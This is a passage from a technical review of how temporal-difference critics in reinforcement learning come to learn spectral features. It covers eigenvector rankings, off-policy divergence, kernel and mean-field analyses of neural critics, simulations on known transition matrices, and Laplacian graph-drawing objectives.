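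Singular vectors are always real and orthogonal, and they are less sensitive to sampling error than eigenvectors. But their span is generally not invariant under P^π, which can map a function in the span to one outside it. In a non-reversible chain, singular vectors suit a critic trained by Monte Carlo, but they are the wrong reference for testing the TD theorem about resting points.

The remaining candidate replaces the chain with a reversible one. Seabrook and Wiskott describe the construction, called additive reversibilization. With D again holding the long-run visit frequencies, the chain run backwards has the transition operator D^(-1)(P^π)ᵀD. The average of the forward and backward operators,

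P_sym = ½[P^π + D^(-1)(P^π)ᵀD],

is reversible and has real eigenvectors. It preserves the long-run visits and the total traffic between each pair of states, counting both directions. On the three-state cycle, P_sym steps either way with probability 1/2. Every walker on the ring of three, whatever its clockwise preference p, has this same symmetrised chain. The eigenvectors of P_sym can therefore show that the states form a ring, but not which way the agent goes around it or whether it has a preference.

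Symmetrising also changes the dynamics over longer times. Two steps around the cycle take the agent to the state behind it. If we symmetrise this two-step chain, the agent moves to one neighbour or the other and never stays put. If we symmetrise first and then take two steps, it returns to its starting state half the time. Seabrook and Wiskott point out that, for this reason, symmetrising P^π and symmetrising the successor representation generally give different eigenvectors. The "symmetrised" eigenvectors reported in two papers can therefore be different functions, even for the same environment.

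### Real part or modulus

When eigenvalues are complex, which ones count as "top" depends on how they are ranked. For example, an agent might walk around a loop of six states while a lamp switches on and off independently, keeping its current setting with probability 0.7 at each step. This environment has 12 states, and different rankings put three of its patterns in different orders at γ = 0.9.

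| Pattern | λ | Real part | Modulus | Modulus of 1/(1 − γλ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest wave around the loop (a pair) | 0.5 ± 0.87i | 0.5 | 1 | 1.05 |
| Lamp on or off | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.56 |
| Alternating states of the loop | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.53 |

TD learning in small steps ranks patterns by the real part α of their eigenvalues, because errors decay at rate 1 − γα. The long wave therefore lasts longest, followed by the lamp and then the alternating pattern. In this example, the same ranking determines which fixed points are stable when the readout is solved.

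An algorithm that replaces its whole estimate in each round still ranks eigenvectors by the modulus of their eigenvalues. The alternating pattern therefore ties with the long wave, and both rank above the lamp. Ghosh and Bellemare similarly compute the Schur basis by orthogonal iteration, which repeatedly applies P^π to a set of features and makes them orthonormal again. With d features, the iteration converges if the d-th eigenvalue is strictly larger in modulus than the next. It does not converge on the six-state loop with three features, because six eigenvalues have modulus 1.

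They also approximate this procedure with a neural network that predicts its own features at the next step, using a target network that they refresh only occasionally. A deep critic that fits a frozen target closely before each refresh should likewise behave more like the replacement algorithm than like small-step TD. It may then retain fast oscillations that it should lose first under the usual spectral account.

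The successor representation preserves the order of the transition matrix's real eigenvalues, but not always that of its complex ones. Ranking the successor representation's eigenvalues by modulus can put a real mode ahead of a complex mode that decays more slowly, so a comparison with "the top eigenvectors of the successor representation" may use the wrong functions.

### Data from another policy

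Many deep agents learn from stored experience from older versions of the policy. The matrix D then contains the state frequencies in this data, which differ from the current policy's stationary distribution. With identity cumulants, the fixed points are the invariant subspaces of ΨD.

If P^π is reversible, the eigenvalues of ΨD are real however the data weight the states, because rescaling turns ΨD into a symmetric matrix. Uneven data can therefore shift and reorder the resting subspaces but cannot introduce rotation through complex eigenvalues.

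For a non-reversible chain, the distribution of the data across states can even remove rotation. On the three-state cycle with equal weights, two features rotate forever. If the three states instead supply 60%, 30% and 10% of the data, the eigenvalues of ΨD at γ = 0.9 are all real (3.40, 0.18 and 0.11) and two features have a stable equilibrium, even though the agent still goes around the cycle in the same direction. Whether the features settle, and on what, can therefore depend on the composition of a replay buffer.

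Off-policy data can also prevent the readout from converging. Ghosh and Bellemare discuss a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in which both states lead to the second one. Give the critic a single feature with the values 1 and 2, and let γ = 0.9. The readout converges if

d₁ · 1 · (1 − 0.9 · 2) + d₂ · 2 · (2 − 0.9 · 2) = −0.8d₁ + 0.4d₂

is positive, where d₁ and d₂ are the states' shares of the data. The policy's own long-run data all come from the second state, and the result is 0.4. With equal shares it is −0.2 and the readout diverges. If the feature is instead the constant eigenvector, the result is 0.1 for any shares.

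TD learning with the constant feature is stable here because of a general theorem by Ghosh and Bellemare. If the features are orthonormal under the data weighting and span an invariant subspace of P^π, TD learning of the readout is stable for every data distribution. Features that keep rotating through non-invariant subspaces lack this guarantee. Good value predictions imply neither orthonormality nor invariance, so a critic that is accurate on-policy may still be unstable on other data.

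Symmetrising with off-policy weights causes a related problem, because the averaged matrix is no longer a transition operator and its eigenvalues can exceed 1. In the two-state example with equal shares, the largest eigenvalue is 1.21 and its eigenvector is (1, 2.41), close to the feature that diverged. Ghosh and Bellemare prove that the remaining eigenvectors are stable if those with eigenvalues of 1/γ or more are discarded. They tested this in the four-room grid, evaluating a near-optimal policy on data from a uniform policy. The reduced basis was stable but performed poorly, because the discarded eigenvectors contained information relevant to the reward. Singular vectors of Ψ gave low errors but were unstable for most small numbers of features. The Schur basis was stable, and it was accurate when given enough features.

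### Spectral gaps and the readout

On-policy data prevent divergence even when the chain is non-reversible. *Bounds on Spectral Gaps for Non-Reversible Markov Chains* (Lamperski, June 2026) gives a convergence rate for TD with fixed features and average reward instead of a discount. The rate depends on the Dirichlet spectral gap, which for an irreducible chain (one where the agent can get from any state to any other) equals 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of P_sym. The more common absolute gap is 1 minus the largest modulus among the eigenvalues of P^π other than 1.

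The absolute gap and the Dirichlet gap can differ greatly. For a chain that flips between two states at every step, Lamperski finds an absolute gap of 0 and a Dirichlet gap of 2. For the three-state cycle, they are 0 and 1.5. The absolute gap is zero in both cases because the agent's position never becomes random, but TD learning depends on the Dirichlet gap. Lamperski also proves that a positive absolute gap implies a positive Dirichlet gap, and that every irreducible chain on finitely many states has a positive Dirichlet gap.

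For one-step TD, the readout's expected error then decays at a rate no lower than the Dirichlet gap times the smallest eigenvalue of the features' centered covariance matrix. This requires that the features be linearly independent and that their span not contain the constant vector. Earlier analyses of actor-critic methods, which train a policy alongside a critic, often assumed such a bound without proving it. The spectral theory predicts that a critic with many cumulants will learn the constant vector, which would violate the second condition. With a discount, that condition is unnecessary. For errors with mean zero, the same calculation gives a decay rate of at least (1 − γ) + γ × gap. On the cycle at γ = 0.9, this bound is 0.1 + 1.35 = 1.45, which equals the rate at which the complex pair decayed under a frozen readout.

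When features are learned, the bound is relevant to the assumption that the readout keeps up with them. The readout settles quickly if the gap is large and the features are far from redundant, so it can track features that move slowly. The bound gives no information about where the features go. On the three-state cycle, the readout for v converges equally fast whichever way v points, but v never stops rotating.

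## Theory for nonlinear neural networks

Nearly all the theorems so far assume tabular features. In a real network, correcting the value of one video-game screen also changes the values of similar screens. This similarity depends on the input and the architecture, neither of which appears in P^π.

### TD learning through a kernel

Let g(s) be the gradient of V̂(s) with respect to all of the network's weights. A TD step at state s' moves the weights along δ(s')g(s'), which changes the estimate at s by δ(s') times the inner product g(s)·g(s'). These inner products form a matrix K, the network's kernel. If the agent visits all states equally often, the estimates follow

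dV/dt = K(r − (I − γP^π)V),

which is the form Lyle and colleagues use. For a table of values K is the identity, and for a critic with fixed features and a trained readout it is ΦΦᵀ. In most networks K changes during training. But if the hidden layers become infinitely wide, with the usual scaling of the weights, K keeps its initial value (the neural tangent kernel), and the equation is linear again.

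The error then decays as exp(−tK(I − γP^π)). As in the tabular case, the reward does not appear, but the slow directions are now those of K(I − γP^π) rather than P^π alone. Lyle and colleagues point out that these directions generally have no closed form in terms of the separate eigenvectors of K and P^π.

The exception is when K and P^π share their eigenvectors. An eigenvector with eigenvalue κ under K and λ under P^π then has the rate κ(1 − γλ). If the kernel on the three-state row equalled the successor representation Ψ, with eigenvalues 10, 1.82 and 0.69, all three rates would be exactly 1, as in Monte Carlo learning on a table. So a network whose bias perfectly matched the layout would not learn some eigenvectors faster than others. Real networks usually favour functions that vary smoothly with the input, and Lyle and colleagues describe this as working against TD learning's tendency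 to fit the jagged parts first.

In this limit the hidden features barely change from their random initial values. The layout affects how the value error decays but has almost no effect on the features, so any smooth features in such a network come from the inputs and the initialisation.

### Two ends that look alike

Suppose the critic of the three-state row receives a picture of each state, and the pictures of the two ends are nearly the same. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2026), in *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation*, give a formula for the kernel of wide ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. With one hidden layer, two inputs of unit length with inner product 0.95 have a kernel entry of 0.90, where identical inputs would have 1. Perpendicular inputs have 0.16.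 To keep the arithmetic simple, let the two ends have kernel entry 0.9 with each other and 0 with the middle. At γ = 0.9 the rates become:

| Pattern | Rate with a table | Rate with this kernel |
|---|---|---|
| slope, (1, 0, −1) | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| constant, or nearly so: (0.95, 1, 0.95) with the kernel | 0.10 | 0.145 |
| middle against ends: (1, −2, 1) with the table, (1, −1, 1) with the kernel | 1.45 | 1.90 |

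The slope, which tells the two ends apart, is now the slowest pattern. With the reward on the right and all estimates starting at zero, the estimates at t = 5 are 1.68, 1.48 and 2.12 from left to right. The left-hand state, which is farthest from the reward, looks more valuable than the middle, because corrections meant for the right-hand state have leaked into it. This ordering lasts until about t = 10. With a table, the left-hand estimate never exceeds the middle one. (Using 0.16 in place of 0 changes the numbers slightly but not the ordering at t = 5.)

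The critic still reaches the true values eventually, because K is invertible. St-Arnaud and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the kernel of an infinitely wide deep ReLU network has only positive eigenvalues, so in principle any difference between inputs is enough for the critic to learn separate values for them. If the two pictures were identical, the estimates would settle at 3.45, 3.10 and 3.45, and more training would not separate the estimates for the two ends.

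Conversely, states one step apart can look different. Lyle and colleagues give the example of consecutive frames on either side of a door between two levels of a video game. They expect closeness in appearance and closeness in transitions to agree in most settings of interest, but this is an assumption about environments, and anyone interpreting a particular critic would have to check it.

TD critics learn smooth components late, which also affects their predictions for states outside the training data. Lyle and colleagues fitted value functions on random graphs with a kernel built from the 20 smoothest eigenvectors. Adding training states improved predictions for other states when the target was the value function or its smooth part, but not when it was the jagged part. A TD critic that has learned only the jagged part therefore generalizes little to unseen states.

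### When generalisation causes divergence

If the data follow the policy and K is fixed and invertible, the errors decay even when the dynamics are not reversible. They can grow when a target depends on a state that the agent never trains on. If one trained state leads to one untrained state, and raising the first estimate by 1 raises the second by k, the TD error changes at rate γk − 1 and grows whenever γk exceeds 1. The earlier two-state example with feature values 1 and 2 has k = 2 and diverges at rate 0.8 if the agent trains only on the first state.

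Lyle and colleagues simulated this on a circle of 50 states with updates on only 40 of them. At γ = 0.99, a kernel that generalised widely diverged under TD but not under Monte Carlo training. Narrow kernels fitted the trained states and predicted zero on the rest.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) gives a general condition for divergence. Let G(X, X) be the matrix of kernel entries between training inputs, and G(X*, X) the matrix of those between the inputs used in the targets and the training inputs. Once the kernel and the greedy actions have settled, and for infinitesimal steps, the TD errors diverge exactly when γG(X*, X) − G(X, X) has an eigenvalue with positive real part. This matrix contains no rewards. For discounts of about 0.99 and above, *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (2022) uses a theorem by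 Achiam and colleagues to argue that small off-diagonal kernel entries are enough for convergence. A network with such a kernel generalises little between states, which also brings it closer to the tabular theory.

### Frozen targets and moving kernels

Deep agents usually train on small batches and hold the target fixed for many steps. St-Arnaud and colleagues extend the wide-network analysis to both practices in deterministic environments and prove that the kernel stays constant. The choice and order of the batches still affect the final estimates.

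Freezing the target y separates the effect of the network's kernel K from that of the environment's transition matrix P^π. Between target refreshes, the value estimates on the full data follow dV/dt = K(y − V), so only K determines which patterns the critic learns first. P^π enters when the agent computes the next target. If the critic fits each target completely, K no longer affects the result, and the method reduces to the replacement algorithm described earlier. If the intervals between refreshes are short, both K and P^π affect the estimates.

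*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) uses the same kind of analysis. It assumes that the dataset and policy are fixed, but both change while an agent is still improving.

Lyle and colleagues also analyze the effect of finite steps. To second order, the correction includes a penalty on the size of the TD loss's gradient and a term that compares the gradients at a state with those at its expected successor. They argue that, because early TD targets are not smooth, training discourages updates at one state from affecting others, so the network behaves more like a table. They acknowledge that a preference for aligned gradients seems to conflict with this, and respond with an informal argument.

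### The mean-field account

*Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2020) uses a different infinite-width limit to let the features change. Its critic is a two-layer network that averages m hidden units and multiplies the average by a number α. As m grows, the paper describes the network by the distribution of its units' weights, which changes during TD learning. Setting α = √m gives the fixed-kernel regime, while keeping α constant as m grows allows the features to change.

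For a fixed policy and on-policy data, they prove that the smallest mean squared value error reached by time T is at most

A/((1 − γ)T) + C/((1 − γ)α),

where A and C are constants. The first term vanishes with training but the second does not. They also bound how far the distribution moves from its starting point by an amount proportional to 1/α². Doubling α therefore halves the remaining error in the bound and cuts the permitted movement to a quarter. Since TD learning in general is not gradient descent on any quantity, the proof shows instead that the distribution approaches a solution for as long as the error stays large.

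Zhang and colleagues describe the features as converging to the "optimal" ones, which could easily mislead someone interpreting the network. "Optimal" here means that the network attains the best value function it can represent. Different distributions of units can produce the same value function, just as the single feature V^π and the three eigenvectors did on the row, and the theorem doesn't show whether the units encode the layout. The paper also uses "features" to mean the gradients of each unit's output, which include more than the outputs of the last hidden layer. The proof relies on a solution close to the initial distribution, so much of what the units encode may be left over from initialisation.

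The theorem improved on the fixed-kernel results by allowing features to depend on the data. However, it requires bounded, smooth hidden units, which excludes ReLU, and extending it to Q-learning requires an additional condition that Zhang and colleagues describe as strong.

### Quadratic signals in a ReLU critic

Li and colleagues, whose quadratic environments came up earlier, prove more about what the features pick up. An episode has H stages, each with its own critic. At every stage the agent observes a point x on a sphere in d dimensions. The environment also contains D − 1 quadratic functions of x, written g_h(x) at stage h, which the agent does not know. Compared with a uniform draw, the density of the next observation x' is

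1 + (τω/D)(T_a g_h(x))·g_{h+1}(x'),

where the matrix T_a depends on the action and τ and ω lie between 0 and 1. The next observation is therefore mostly random, with a slight tilt that depends on the current one. The reward depends on x through the same functions, so the expected TD target is c_a + xᵀC_a x, where the matrix C_a combines the immediate reward with the correlation between g_{h+1} and the estimate of the next stage's values.

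The hidden units start in pairs with equal input weights and opposite output weights, so the critic initially predicts zero for every input but has nonzero gradients. To isolate the change in the features after one TD step, Li and colleagues keep the output weights at their initial values and measure how strongly the resulting output correlates with xᵀC_a x. This correlation increases if the target has a large enough quadratic part and there are enough data and hidden units.

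They also compare the updated critic with a copy that receives the same new output weights but keeps its old hidden weights. For a wide network, averaged over the data, the full update moves the prediction toward the quadratic part 2(d + 1) times as far as the output-only update, or 22 times as far when d = 10. The hidden weights contribute 2d + 1 times as much of this movement as the output weights.

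These contributions are eigenvalues of the network's initial kernel on quadratic functions, so the result stays close to the fixed-kernel theory. The same calculation shows that, for d = 10, the network's own bias makes the full update respond about 44 times as strongly to the constant part of the target as to the quadratic part. Each hidden weight vector also moves little during training. The distance it moves is at most proportional to 1/√m, and for d = 10 this is less than 22% of the vector's initial length at the smallest width the theorem allows.

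A suitable readout can still extract the new information. Li and colleagues construct one by multiplying the initial output weights by a large factor, about 69 for d = 10, two actions and an effective step size of 1. This readout reproduces the target with an error that shrinks as data and width grow. An experimenter who plotted the hidden units one by one could easily miss this signal.

### Learning before the reward

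In a narrower version of the environment, the agent has two actions, a = +1 and a = −1, and only the last stage gives a reward, 1/2 + a·g_{H,1}(x)/(8D), where g_{H,1} is the first hidden quadratic. The agent explores by choosing actions at random. The true value of this random policy is exactly 1/2 at every earlier stage, whatever the observation, so a critic that evaluated it accurately would only have to learn a constant at those stages.

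The signal comes from taking the better action in the target. Suppose the next stage's critic has learned the values c + βg and c − βg for the two actions, with a small positive β. Their average is c, but their maximum is c + β|g|, which correlates with g. The transitions carry this correlation back to the current observation and give the earlier critic a quadratic target. β therefore only needs to be positive, not accurate. The last stage gets its first informative update at step 1, the stage before it at step 2, and so on, while the later critics keep improving.

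Li and colleagues prove that errors in the difference between the actions' values then shrink exponentially with the number of updates, down to a floor that depends on the amount of data and the width. The difference between the actions' optimal values also shrinks quickly with each stage back from the reward, by a factor of at least 480 when d = 10 and D = 2. The theorem bounds the absolute error, which at early stages may be larger than this optimal difference. The paper gives explicit data requirements for a positive gain in alignment at the last two stages. For earlier stages, it also assumes that the optimal difference stands out from the sampling noise.

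All D − 1 quadratics influence the next observation, but the optimal values at each stage depend only on the one connected to the reward. If the last stage's reward used g_{H,2} instead of g_{H,1}, its critic's features would align with g_{H,2}, even with the same transitions. The transitions thus determine which signals are available, and the reward determines which of them the features align with. This agrees with the single-reward theory.

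Li and colleagues do not claim that features converge to eigenvectors, and their environment would be poorly suited to testing for this. An episode never returns to an earlier stage, so the transition operator over all stages has only the eigenvalues 1, for the constant function, and 0. It therefore has no graded series of slow patterns that TD learning could rank.

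## Simulations where the transition matrix is known

A direct test of the spectral theorems needs an environment small enough that its eigenvectors can be computed. Three of the papers discussed so far include such tests. Each writes down P^π, simulates the average TD equations instead of sampling transitions, and compares the resulting features with the computed eigenvectors. When a theorem has a complete proof, such a simulation mainly checks the algebra. It is more informative in cases the proofs don't cover, including asymmetric dynamics, a handful of cumulants instead of one per state, and readouts that learn at an ordinary rate.

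| Simulation | Environment | Features | What the critic predicts | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Lan and colleagues | random matrices, 50 states | 3 | identity cumulants | solved |
| Le Lan and colleagues | four rooms | 5 | random cumulants of four kinds | solved |
| Tang and Munos | random matrices, 30 states | 2 | 1 to 8 random rewards | solved, or learning at 1 or 10 times the features' rate |
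| Lyle and Rowland | four rooms, 105 states | 10 | a reward of zero, with 1, 20 or 200 heads | frozen or trained |

### Subspace distance and chance

Le Lan and colleagues measure how well d learned features Φ match d computed directions Φ* by

dist(Φ, Φ*) = 1 − Tr(P_Φ* P_Φ)/d,

where P_Φ = Φ(ΦᵀΦ)^(-1)Φᵀ is the matrix that projects any function on the states onto the span of Φ. The trace adds up the squared cosines of the d angles between the two subspaces, so the distance is the average squared sine of those angles. With three features, matching two eigenvectors exactly and missing the third completely gives 0.33. A distance of 0.05 could mean that all three directions are off by 13 degrees, or that two are exact and one is off by 23.

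For d random features and S states, the expected distance is 1 − d/S rather than 1, because a random direction in S dimensions has, on average, a fraction d/S of its squared length inside any fixed d-dimensional subspace. With 3 features and 50 states, this chance level is 0.94, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 across random subspaces. It falls as features are added, and is 0.74 with 256 features and 1,000 states. How impressive a given distance is therefore depends on the number of features and states in the experiment.

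If the learned and computed subspaces share the constant vector but are otherwise unrelated, the expected distance for 3 features and 50 states falls to 0.64.

### Random matrices with 50 states

For their first test, Le Lan and colleagues generated 30 random transition matrices with 50 states and a full set of real eigenvectors, and some symmetric ones. They gave the critic identity cumulants, weighted all states equally and recomputed the readout at every step. They then trained three features for 100,000 steps with a step size of 0.08, using TD, Monte Carlo or residual-gradient updates, and averaged the results over 30 seeds.

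On the asymmetric matrices, the TD features reached the top three-dimensional invariant subspace of P^π, and the Monte Carlo features reached the top left singular vectors of the successor representation. On the symmetric matrices, both methods reached the same subspace, as the theory predicts.

The asymmetric result is more valuable because no proof shows that the features settle in that case. The simulations suggest that cycling and divergence are at least not typical when the eigenvectors are real. Le Lan and colleagues chose real eigenvectors to avoid convergence problems, so the simulations do not cover agents that travel in loops.

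The residual-gradient runs can serve as a control. Under this design, the residual loss measures how much of the identity matrix the columns of (I − γP^π)Φ fail to reproduce. Any three independent columns reproduce three of the 50 equally weighted directions, so the loss is the same for every choice of features and its gradient is zero. The features should therefore stay at their random starting point, at a distance of about 0.94 from either target. A fall in the TD curve then comes from the TD updates, not from a general effect of training.

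### Random cumulants in four rooms

Identity cumulants require one prediction per state. The second test of Le Lan and colleagues asks how well random cumulants can replace them. The environment is a grid of four connected rooms, and the agent follows an epsilon-greedy policy with ε = 0.8, which means that it acts at random 80% of the time. They trained five features for 500,000 steps with a step size of 0.005 and varied the number of cumulants, drawing them in four ways:

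- standard Gaussian, with an independent random number for each state;
- Gaussian, rescaled so that each cumulant has length 1;
- orthogonal, with all cumulants perpendicular and of length 1;
- random indicators, which are 1 in some states and 0 in the others.

Under TD, the standard Gaussian cumulants gave the largest distance from the top invariant subspace however many there were. The rescaled ones did better, indicators did well for many of the numbers tried, and orthogonal cumulants did best once there were enough of them. Under Monte Carlo training, by contrast, indicators were the worst overall. (The captions give 30 seeds for this experiment and the appendix gives three, so it is hard to know how much weight the smaller differences can bear.)

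The success of orthogonal cumulants fits the theory, because a full set of them makes RRᵀ exactly the identity. With independent Gaussian cumulants, RRᵀ only approaches the identity. When there are as many Gaussian cumulants as states, some directions receive almost no weight and others receive about four times the average.

The gap between the two Gaussian schemes is harder to explain by resting points. On a grid of about 100 states, a standard Gaussian cumulant has a length of about 10, give or take 7%. Dividing each cumulant by its length is therefore close to dividing them all by 10, which would not change the resting points. But the cumulants' size enters the feature update twice, through the TD errors and through the readout, so features with standard Gaussian cumulants move about 100 times as far in each step.

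Large steps can also slow later learning. With a solved readout, every update is perpendicular to the existing features, so each finite step makes them slightly longer, whereas the continuous equations keep their lengths fixed. Longer features need a smaller readout, which makes later feature updates smaller. Le Lan and colleagues conclude that the length of the cumulants matters for TD training. This may be mainly because it changes the effective step size. A test with separately tuned step sizes could settle the question.

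They also prove a bound for Monte Carlo training with T standard Gaussian cumulants. Let σ_1, σ_2, … be the singular values of the successor representation in decreasing order, and let p = T − d. The expected distance between the features and the top d left singular vectors, on a sine-based scale that also runs from 0 to 1, is at most

√(d/(p − 1)) · σ_{d+1}/σ_d + (e√T/p) · √(Σ_{j>d} σ_j²)/σ_d.

For five features on the 100-state row used earlier, at γ = 0.9, the bound is 1.08 with 100 cumulants, which is too large to rule anything out. It falls to 0.1 only at about 10,600 cumulants. The real distance may be much smaller than the bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee that a modest number of random tasks is enough when the singular values decline gradually.

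### One reward or several

Tang and Munos get more encouraging results on 100 random problems with 30 states each. Their general transition matrices are weighted averages of a random permutation matrix (95%), which sends each state to one fixed successor, and a random doubly stochastic matrix (5%), whose rows and columns all sum to 1. The resulting chains are very likely to be non-reversible. They start with two orthonormal features, draw rewards from a standard Gaussian, and solve the continuous equations numerically.

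"Spectral structure in the features of temporal-difference critics" first tracked the weighted value error E, which provably falls when the dynamics are reversible. It compared a readout that learns as fast as the features, one that learns ten times faster and one that is always solved. Without the assumption of reversibility, the median error still fell in all three cases, fastest with the solved readout, although the decrease was not always monotonic.

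They measured the features with their trace objective f instead of a subspace distance, and divided f by the sum of the two largest eigenvalues of the symmetrised successor representation, (Ψ + Ψᵀ)/2. They compared three settings: five rewards with general dynamics, one reward with general dynamics, and one reward with symmetric dynamics. The median trace tended to rise in every setting, though again not always monotonically. With general dynamics, five rewards led to a higher trace than one.

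They then tested the general matrices with 1, 2, 4 and 8 rewards. More rewards made the median trace rise faster and end higher. According to the plot's caption, four rewards are enough for very good features. The text gives the number as eight, and counts a normalised trace above 0.8 as good. Both are far below the 30 rewards that the theorem's exact condition would require.

The structure of these matrices may explain why so few rewards were enough. A random permutation of 30 states consists of about four separate loops on average. If we assume for simplicity that the doubly stochastic part is uniform, the agent follows its loop 95% of the time and otherwise jumps to a random state. Apart from the constant function, the slowest functions then have eigenvalue 0.95 and take a single value on each loop, so they distinguish between loops but not between positions within a loop.

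With loops of 15, 8, 5 and 2 states and γ = 0.9, the value function of a single random reward has about 90% of its expected squared length along the constant and these three slow functions. Even one reward therefore moves the features toward slow functions, and a few rewards cover most of these functions. The number of rewards needed probably depends more on how many slow functions stand out from the rest than on the number of states. An environment with a gradual spectrum, such as a long row, should require more rewards.

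In the same example, a critic can have a trace above 0.8 even if its features do not distinguish any two loops. At γ = 0.9, the successor representation multiplies the constant by 10 and each loop function by 6.9, so a critic whose features capture only the constant scores at least 0.59. At γ = 0.99, the factors are 100 and 16.8, and capturing the constant alone gives a score of 0.86, which would count as good. The three loop functions also share an eigenvalue in this simplified version, so the second eigenvector is not unique. Two critics could therefore have the same trace but second features that separate different loops.

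The symmetric and general problems also differ in more than symmetry. Tang and Munos build their symmetric matrices by averaging a random doubly stochastic matrix with its transpose, and they leave out the permutation. The symmetric problems therefore lack the strong loops of the general ones, so a difference between their curves could come from the symmetry or from the missing loops. The comparison between one reward and five on general matrices doesn't have this problem.

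The result may not transfer to a critic with many more features, because some directions are undetermined when there are fewer rewards than features. A last layer of 256 units would need at least 256 independent rewards, even if the environment has only a few slow functions.

### When the heads learn too

In the simulations so far, the features were always examined with a solved readout. Lyle and Rowland also let the readouts learn by the ordinary TD equation in their reward-free four-room simulation, where frozen heads had led to smooth features. The policy was uniformly random. They initialized the ten features with either independent Gaussian numbers or the outputs of a random two-layer network, ran the equations to t = 100, and inspected heat maps of single features and the features' dot products with the eigenvectors.

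With 20 trained heads, a feature first came to resemble a smooth eigenvector, such as the one with the fifth-largest eigenvalue. It later converged to the most jagged eigenvector, which has the most negative of the 105 eigenvalues. Lyle and Rowland call the relationship intriguing and leave its analysis to future work. Lyle repeats the result in the thesis without explaining it further.

This is the one simulation that goes against the spectral account, and it concerns the situation of an ordinary agent that trains all its weights before finding any reward. It is also puzzling, because the simplest version of the same equations predicts the opposite. For a single feature φ with readout weights w on its heads and no reward,

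dφ/dt = −‖w‖²(I − γP^π)φ.

The readout affects only the speed of the process, so the smooth parts of φ should outlast the jagged ones, as they do with frozen heads. The ten-feature case is harder because features can interact through their readouts, but this calculation gives no reason to expect a jagged result.

One possible cause is the numerical method. If a program advances this equation in steps of size h, each step multiplies the component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − h‖w‖²(1 − γλ). Once h‖w‖²(1 − γλ) exceeds 2, that component grows and flips sign at every step. The component with the most negative eigenvalue crosses this threshold first. A step that is slightly too large would therefore make the feature look smooth early, while the intermediate components die out, and jagged later. Repeating the simulation with smaller steps would show whether this happened. Even if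 it did, the result would be of some practical interest, because a real agent with too high a learning rate could fail in the same way.

Lyle and Rowland's other tabular experiment, the policy iteration on a chain described earlier, computes its features directly instead of training them, so it tests whether spectral features would be useful, not whether TD learning finds them. The angle between one policy's singular vectors and another policy's value function grew with the number of improvement steps between the two policies. Features that perfectly matched one policy's spectrum would therefore become less suitable as the agent improved.

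### What a known matrix leaves out

These runs support the theorems as descriptions of the idealised equations, and they extend that support to asymmetric matrices with real eigenvectors and to problems with a few random rewards. They are much weaker evidence about deep agents, because the simulations leave out several factors that could prevent the same outcome.

The first is sampling noise. Each update in these simulations uses the exact average over next states, while an agent sees one next state at a time. A solved readout makes the average TD errors perpendicular to the features, but the errors in a small batch are not, so the features' lengths and angles can drift. Noise matters most for directions that separate slowly, and these environments, with at most 105 states, have fewer closely spaced eigenvalues than a large one would.

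Every simulation that trains features uses tabular updates, so generalisation between states is also missing. Initialising the features from a random network, as Lyle and Rowland sometimes do, changes only their starting values, because later updates still treat each state separately. The effects of similar-looking states seen in the kernel examples therefore could not appear in any of these runs.

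Every simulation that trains features keeps the policy fixed, so the eigenvectors of P^π don't change and training can run for as long as the features need to match them. The chain experiment changes the policy but trains no features. The simulations therefore don't test, even in a grid of 100 states, how quickly learned features can follow eigenvectors that change with the policy.

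## Networks trained directly to output Laplacian eigenvectors

The tabular simulations could not show whether a neural network, which shares weights across states, can represent the top eigenvectors. A separate line of work tests this by training networks on transitions alone, without values or rewards, to minimise a loss whose best solution is the smoothest eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian. When P^π is symmetric, these are its top eigenvectors. The results show that networks can represent these eigenvectors and that the eigenvectors are useful. They don't show that a critic trained on reward finds them, because the researchers chose the loss to have that solution.

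### The graph drawing objective

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, borrowed their loss from graph drawing, where the aim is to lay out a network of nodes so that connected nodes lie close together. For d features f_1 to f_d, the loss is

G = ½ E[Σ_k (f_k(s) − f_k(s'))²],

where s is a state drawn from the policy's long-run visits and s' is the state that follows it. Features that never varied would make G zero, so Wu and colleagues also require the features to be orthonormal:

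E[f_j(s)f_k(s)] = δ_jk, where δ_jk is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise.

One feature can then be constant, but the others must vary across states, and G is smallest when they vary slowly along transitions.

G squares the difference between the features of s and s', so swapping the two states does not change it. Its Laplacian is therefore L = I − P_sym, where P_sym is the symmetrised chain from the discussion of non-reversible dynamics. An eigenvector of P_sym with eigenvalue λ adds ℓ = 1 − λ to the loss, and the minimum of G is the sum of the d smallest values of ℓ. In the three-state row, the constant, the slope and the third eigenvector add 0, 0.5 and 1.5, so the minimum for d = 2 is 0.5.

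A network trained on small batches cannot satisfy the constraint exactly, so Wu and colleagues replace it with a penalty:

β Σ_{j,k} (E[f_j(s)f_k(s)] − δ_jk)².

Squaring an average over one batch would give a biased estimate. They avoid this by drawing two independent states, u and v, and multiplying the two errors. If φ(u) is the vector of all d features at u, the products add up to

(φ(u)·φ(v))² − ‖φ(u)‖² − ‖φ(v)‖² + d.

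The first term pushes the feature vectors of unrelated states toward being orthogonal, and the next two keep the vectors from shrinking to zero. G pulls the vectors of successive states together. Stored transitions are enough to estimate G and these three terms.

The objective G is closely related to the trace f(Φ) that Tang and Munos used to track a critic's features. If the dynamics are symmetric and the features are orthonormal, the same span minimises G and maximises f. Training on G, however, uses a penalty to keep the features orthonormal and requires no cumulants.

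Wu and colleagues tested the method on a four-room grid with 152 states, using transitions from a uniformly random policy. The network received each state as a one-hot vector, a pair of coordinates or a small image. They made the learned features exactly orthonormal, computed G and compared it with the minimum, a test that measures only the span of the features. With all three inputs, the gap was smaller than for two earlier methods by Machado and colleagues, which decompose a matrix of stacked transitions or of learned successor representations.

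### Any rotation does equally well

The two best features for the three-state row, scaled to satisfy the constraint, are (1, 1, 1) and (1.22, 0, −1.22). Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are

- (1.57, 0.71, −0.16)
- (−0.16, 0.71, 1.57)

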